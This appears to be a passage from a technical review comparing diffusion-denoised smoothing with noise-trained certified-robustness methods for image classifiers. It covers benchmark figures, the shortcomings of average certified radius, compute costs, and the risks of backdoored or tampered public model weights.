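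Taking the best σ at each radius also hides the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.5, DRT has a certified accuracy of 30.4% and a clean accuracy of 56.4%. FT-CADIS has a certified accuracy of 23.5% but a clean accuracy of 74.9%, so an operator might well prefer it. At σ = 1.0, however, FT-CADIS has a certified accuracy of 24.2% and a clean accuracy of 49.6%, both lower than DRT's. On ImageNet at ε = 2.0, FT-CADIS has higher certified accuracy than DRT and also higher clean accuracy, at 66.2% against 49.8%.

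### Size, data and test procedure

CAT-RS, the noise-trained forerunner of FT-CADIS, uses a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters as its ImageNet classifier, as did Cohen and colleagues. DDS combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier, for a total 33 times as large as the ResNet-50. FT-CADIS has a smaller classifier, and its total is 25 times as large. Jang and colleagues compare their method with CAT-RS by the number of trainable weights, of which FT-CADIS has only 0.9 million. That number measures how demanding the adaptation is, but every vote uses all 639 million parameters.

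The pretrained classifiers also benefit from outside data. The FT-CADIS classifier was trained on two billion captioned images before it was trained on ImageNet labels, while the noise-trained networks used ImageNet alone. A web collection of that size may also contain some of the test photographs or near copies of them, which would raise test accuracy without improving accuracy on new images.

On ImageNet, the small networks used seem to limit noise training more than the training method itself does. Deng and colleagues added a noise-trained adapter to a large transformer and reached 36.7% certified accuracy at ε = 2.0 without a denoiser. This is close to FT-CADIS and higher than every noise-trained ResNet-50.

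Some differences in test procedure put the pretrained systems at a disadvantage. According to Jang and colleagues, the noise-trained ImageNet methods used 100,000 noisy copies per image and FT-CADIS used 10,000. To certify an image at a radius of 2.5 with σ = 1.0, at most about 0.55% of its copies can be assigned to other classes when there are 100,000 copies, but only about 0.4% when there are 10,000. FT-CADIS would therefore probably have slightly higher certified accuracy at this radius if it were also tested with 100,000 copies.

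DDS could also have used more noise levels. The tables include only three because noise-trained methods must be retrained for each, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a diffusion model can denoise at other levels without retraining. At ε = 1.5 on ImageNet, DDS certifies 38.1% of images with σ = 0.5, where the largest possible radius is 1.60, so almost every vote must be correct. With σ = 0.75, the same radius would require a smaller majority, though the images would be noisier.

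Even the figures copied from earlier papers are uncertain. For SmoothAdv without outside data on CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 73.0% at ε = 0.25, while Carlini and colleagues list 67.4%. The corresponding clean accuracies are 85.0% and 75.6%, so the two tables must refer to different trained models.

The choice of DDS results can change how DDS ranks against noise-trained classifiers. At ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the published 63.0% is higher than every noise-trained result obtained without outside data. The reruns in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and by Xiao and colleagues gave 57.0% and 56.2%, below all the noise-trained methods in the table except Gaussian augmentation. On ImageNet at ε = 2.0, DRT's 30.4% lies between the results of the same two reruns, 24.0% and 31.0%.

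### The same classifier on both sides

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia and colleagues, removes one of these differences by using the same classifier, a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million parameters, for every method it compares on CIFAR-10. The table pairs each noise-trained result with the most similar DDS result.

| ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
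|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| DDS, untuned | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Consistency | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| DDS, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| SmoothAdv, outside data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| DDS, fine-tuned on misleading noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Untuned DDS and Gaussian augmentation are within about two points of each other at every radius. Putting a 50-million-parameter diffusion model in front of a small classifier therefore works about as well as training that classifier on noisy images. Better training improves both approaches by similar amounts, except at ε = 1.0, where the fine-tuned DDS classifiers are ahead.

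The SmoothAdv row needs a correction. Hedayatnia and colleagues do not mention outside data, but their figures match those that Carlini and colleagues list for SmoothAdv with outside data. Their paper therefore overstates how far DDS trails comparable methods. At ε = 0.75, they report untuned DDS as 21.3 points behind the best noise-trained method, but it is 17.9 points behind consistency regularization, which used only CIFAR-10.

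The paper also claims that noise-trained methods lose accuracy faster than DDS as the radius grows, but this is true only when DDS is fine-tuned. Between ε = 0.25 and 1.0, SmoothAdv loses 35 points, DDS without fine-tuning loses 38, and DDS with ordinary fine-tuning loses 27.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the noise-trained figures come from other papers. The DDS figures also have a margin of error of about four points, so at most radii it is uncertain which figure in each pair is higher.

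A ResNet-50 on ImageNet gives almost the same result. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DDS with a clean-trained ResNet-50 matched a noise-trained one at ε = 0.5 and was four points behind at ε = 1.0. The DDS lead on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on the modern classifier behind the denoiser. This is still an advantage, since DDS can use a new classifier as soon as someone publishes it, whereas noise training has to be repeated for each one.

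The Wide-ResNet and diffusion model used by Carlini and colleagues were trained only on CIFAR-10, so they allow a comparison without outside data. Without fine-tuning, the pair trails the ensembles at ε = 0.5 and 1.0. After fine-tuning, it leads Boosting by 3.4 points at ε = 0.5 but trails DRT by 3.4 points at ε = 1.0. DDS can therefore beat noise training at small radii without outside data if the classifier is fine-tuned. However, the two models together have 86 million parameters, about 50 times as many as a ResNet-110.

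When both approaches use outside data, the difference on CIFAR-10 is smaller than in the headline figures. SmoothAdv and untuned DDS are about level at ε = 0.5 (63.4% and 63.0%), and SmoothAdv leads by 7.5 points at ε = 1.0. FT-CADIS leads SmoothAdv by about five points at ε = 0.25 and 0.5, and the two are level at ε = 1.0.

On MNIST, the pattern reverses at ε = 1.25. With a small LeNet classifier for every method, SmoothMix certified 99.0% at ε = 0.25 and 88.3% at ε = 1.25. Untuned DDS certified 93.4% and 89.0%, and the best version fine-tuned on misleading noise reached 92.0% at ε = 1.25. Hedayatnia and colleagues explain that the denoiser returns even a badly disturbed digit to somewhere near the clean digits that the classifier was trained on. Untuned DDS may lack this advantage on CIFAR-10 because small colour photographs are much harder to reconstruct under heavy noise than handwritten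 digits.

### What the average certified radius rewards

Many papers on noise training rank methods by average certified radius (ACR) instead of certified accuracy at fixed radii. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that changed the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based the claim on ACR alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

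Sun and colleagues show the problem with two hypothetical classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, using σ = 1. One classifier gives every image the same label by unanimous vote, so it is right on half of them. The other labels every image correctly, with a vote share of 0.9. The table shows their ACR for different numbers of noisy copies per image.

| Noisy copies | Same label for every image | Right on every image, vote share 0.9 |
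|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier has a higher ACR than the other with 50 copies, a lower one with 100, and a higher one with 200 or more. Its lead then lasts because more unanimous votes keep raising its radius, while the other classifier's radius can never exceed 1.28. With the usual 100,000 copies, the useless classifier has an ACR of about 1.9 and the other about 1.3. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 shows the difference, since the useless classifier certifies half the images and the other certifies all of them.

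ACR behaves this way because the certified radius rises steeply as the vote share for the correct class approaches 1, while an increase that leaves the share below one half adds nothing. A training method can therefore improve ACR by pushing the vote share on easy images toward 1 while sacrificing accuracy on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues found that real training methods do this. On CIFAR-10, the specialised methods gave more images a vote share near 1 than Gaussian augmentation did, but also gave more images a vote share near 0. At the same σ, Gaussian augmentation had the highest clean accuracy. They also measured how strongly each image influenced the network's weights during training. On average, an easy image had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one under Gaussian augmentation, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the five methods they compared. As an example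 of the harm this can cause, they describe a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain people.

As a further test, they tried to raise ACR on purpose. They started from Gaussian augmentation and made three changes:

1. After a warm-up period, drop every training image whose vote share is below a threshold.
2. Show the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius is larger. An image with 16 correct votes out of 16 appears about 1.6 times as often as one at the bottom of the scale.
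3. For easy images, search for noise that causes mistakes and train on it, to push the vote share even closer to 1.

This recipe ignores hard images by design, yet it set a new record for ACR on CIFAR-10.

The same bias can change how DDS ranks. Jang and colleagues reported an ACR of 0.669 for DDS and 0.754 for FT-CADIS, using a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5. But DDS was ahead by 6.2 points in clean accuracy and by 1.9 points in certified accuracy at ε = 0.25, and FT-CADIS led only from ε = 0.5. DDS is therefore the better choice for someone who expects few attacks, or only very small ones, despite its lower ACR.

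Favouring easy images is sometimes reasonable. If an attacker has a budget of 1.0 and σ = 0.5, only images with a vote share of at least 0.977 are safe, so raising a hard image's share from 0.55 to 0.70 does not make it safe. But certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 directly measures protection against this attacker. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares, which lets readers calculate certified accuracy at any radius. The cross-method tables above don't average radii as ACR does, though their columns for large radii also count only images that are easy for the classifier.

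### One network that handles noise by itself

Several hybrid methods aim to keep the benefits of diffusion training without a separate denoiser. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* first trains a network, without labels, to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with different amounts of noise, and different representations to different images. This training doesn't require the network to generate clean images. It then fine-tunes the network on labelled noisy images to turn it into a classifier.

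During certification, one pass through this network replaces the denoiser and the classifier. The diffusion model takes nearly all the running time of DDS, so removing it could save most of that time. However, the user can no longer combine any denoiser with any classifier, and has to fine-tune a separate network for each noise level.

A hybrid that requires less computation uses the diffusion model as a feature extractor. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image and pass it through a frozen diffusion model up to one of its inner blocks. They average the block's output over the image and train a small classification layer on the result. Only this layer needs training, and the diffusion model needs no labels.

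On CIFAR-10, one version with an attention layer had an accuracy of 73% on clean images and 56% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A ViT fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 98% to 0%. On ImageNet, the version with an attention layer had an accuracy of 74.3% on clean images and 39.0% under a ten-step attack.

These accuracies are not certified, and some look unreliable. AutoAttack is a collection of attacks that includes APGD, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails. Accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore be no higher than under APGD alone, yet Yagoda and colleagues report 56% under AutoAttack and 44% under APGD for the same classifier. The classifier's random noise, or a difference in test images or settings, might explain this. Random noise also makes a classifier harder to attack reliably, so accuracy under a better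 attack could be lower than both figures.

A certificate would avoid this problem, and the design already suits one because the classifier adds Gaussian noise first. Certification would only require repeating the classification with fresh noise and counting the votes. However, the radii would be small at the noise levels tested. If the diffusion model uses the common schedule of 1,000 timesteps with linearly increasing noise, timestep 90 corresponds to σ = 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even a unanimous vote across 100,000 noisy copies would then certify a radius of only 0.58.

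### Training and certification costs

Noise training can take more compute than ordinary training, depending on the method. Gaussian augmentation with one noisy copy takes one forward and backward pass per training image. SmoothAdv with four noisy copies and ten attack steps takes 44 such passes, because each attack step processes all four copies and the final update processes them again. Training an ensemble multiplies the compute by the number of networks.

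Untuned DDS requires no training if suitable models already exist. For each noise level, fine-tuning with FT-CADIS took about eight hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards for CIFAR-10 and about 51 hours on four RTX A6000 cards for ImageNet. These figures exclude the time spent training the diffusion model, which someone else had already done. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan might find no public denoiser for it, and training one could take far more compute than training a small classifier on noisy scans.

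Certification, however, is faster with a classifier trained for noise. Zhang and colleagues measured that a ResNet-50 takes about 50 times as long with a diffusion model in front of it as it does alone. An ensemble of 50 noise-trained ResNet-50s could therefore process the same number of noisy copies in about the time that DDS needs with one ResNet-50.

DDS takes 9.4 minutes to certify one photograph at one noise level, so certifying 1,000 photographs takes 6.5 days on one GPU. Fine-tuning the classifier with FT-CADIS takes 8.4 GPU-days. Beyond about 1,300 photographs, certification takes more GPU time than fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues also name certification as the bottleneck of their method.

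PREDICT with 100 noisy copies takes about 5.6 seconds per answer with DDS and 0.11 seconds with a noise-trained ResNet-50. The longer delay would be acceptable in a photo archive but not in a car. DDS therefore suits tasks that have few queries, can use existing public models and need high clean accuracy, while noise training suits tasks with many queries or little time for each answer.

### Trusting public weights

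DDS normally relies on models trained by third parties. Carlini and colleagues downloaded their CIFAR-10 classifier from an individual account on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Hedayatnia and colleagues downloaded their MNIST diffusion model from the same site. Neither model has a known fault, but using a downloaded model means trusting whoever trained it and whoever stored it.

An attacker can add a backdoor to a model, which changes its behaviour only when an input contains a certain pattern. The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, including one with a backdoor. If a photograph of a dog has a certified radius of 0.5, adding a trigger with an l2 norm below 0.5 cannot change the label. But most visible triggers are much larger. For example, changing all 1,200 colour values in a 20×20 pixel square by 0.5 gives an l2 norm of about 17, far larger than any radius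 in the tables.

A photograph with such a trigger could receive a large certificate for the attacker's chosen class, if the trigger remains recognisable under noise. The certificate would be valid, because small changes to that photograph would not alter the wrong label. Measuring certified accuracy on ordinary test images would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contain the trigger.

An attacker could also hide a backdoor in the denoiser. A tampered diffusion model could turn any image containing the trigger into an image of the attacker's chosen class, which an untampered classifier would then label correctly. Fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor, but FT-CADIS on ImageNet leaves the denoiser and about 99% of the classifier's weights as downloaded.

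Tampering with the program itself is more serious, because it can invalidate the certificates. Model weights saved in some file formats can run code when loaded. That code could reuse noise, alter the vote count or show the base classifier the original image, and the theorem would no longer apply. Using a format that stores only numbers, counting the votes in a separate process and verifying the original publisher's checksum reduce this risk. However, a checksum does not help if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model.

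An operator who trains a classifier for noise from scratch controls the weights, but not necessarily the images. An attacker who can add mislabelled pictures with a trigger to the training set can still create a backdoor in the network. However, the operator has less to check than with FT-CADIS. A noise-trained ResNet-50 depends on one training set and one training run, whereas FT-CADIS also depends on two billion captioned images from outside and two large models that other people trained.
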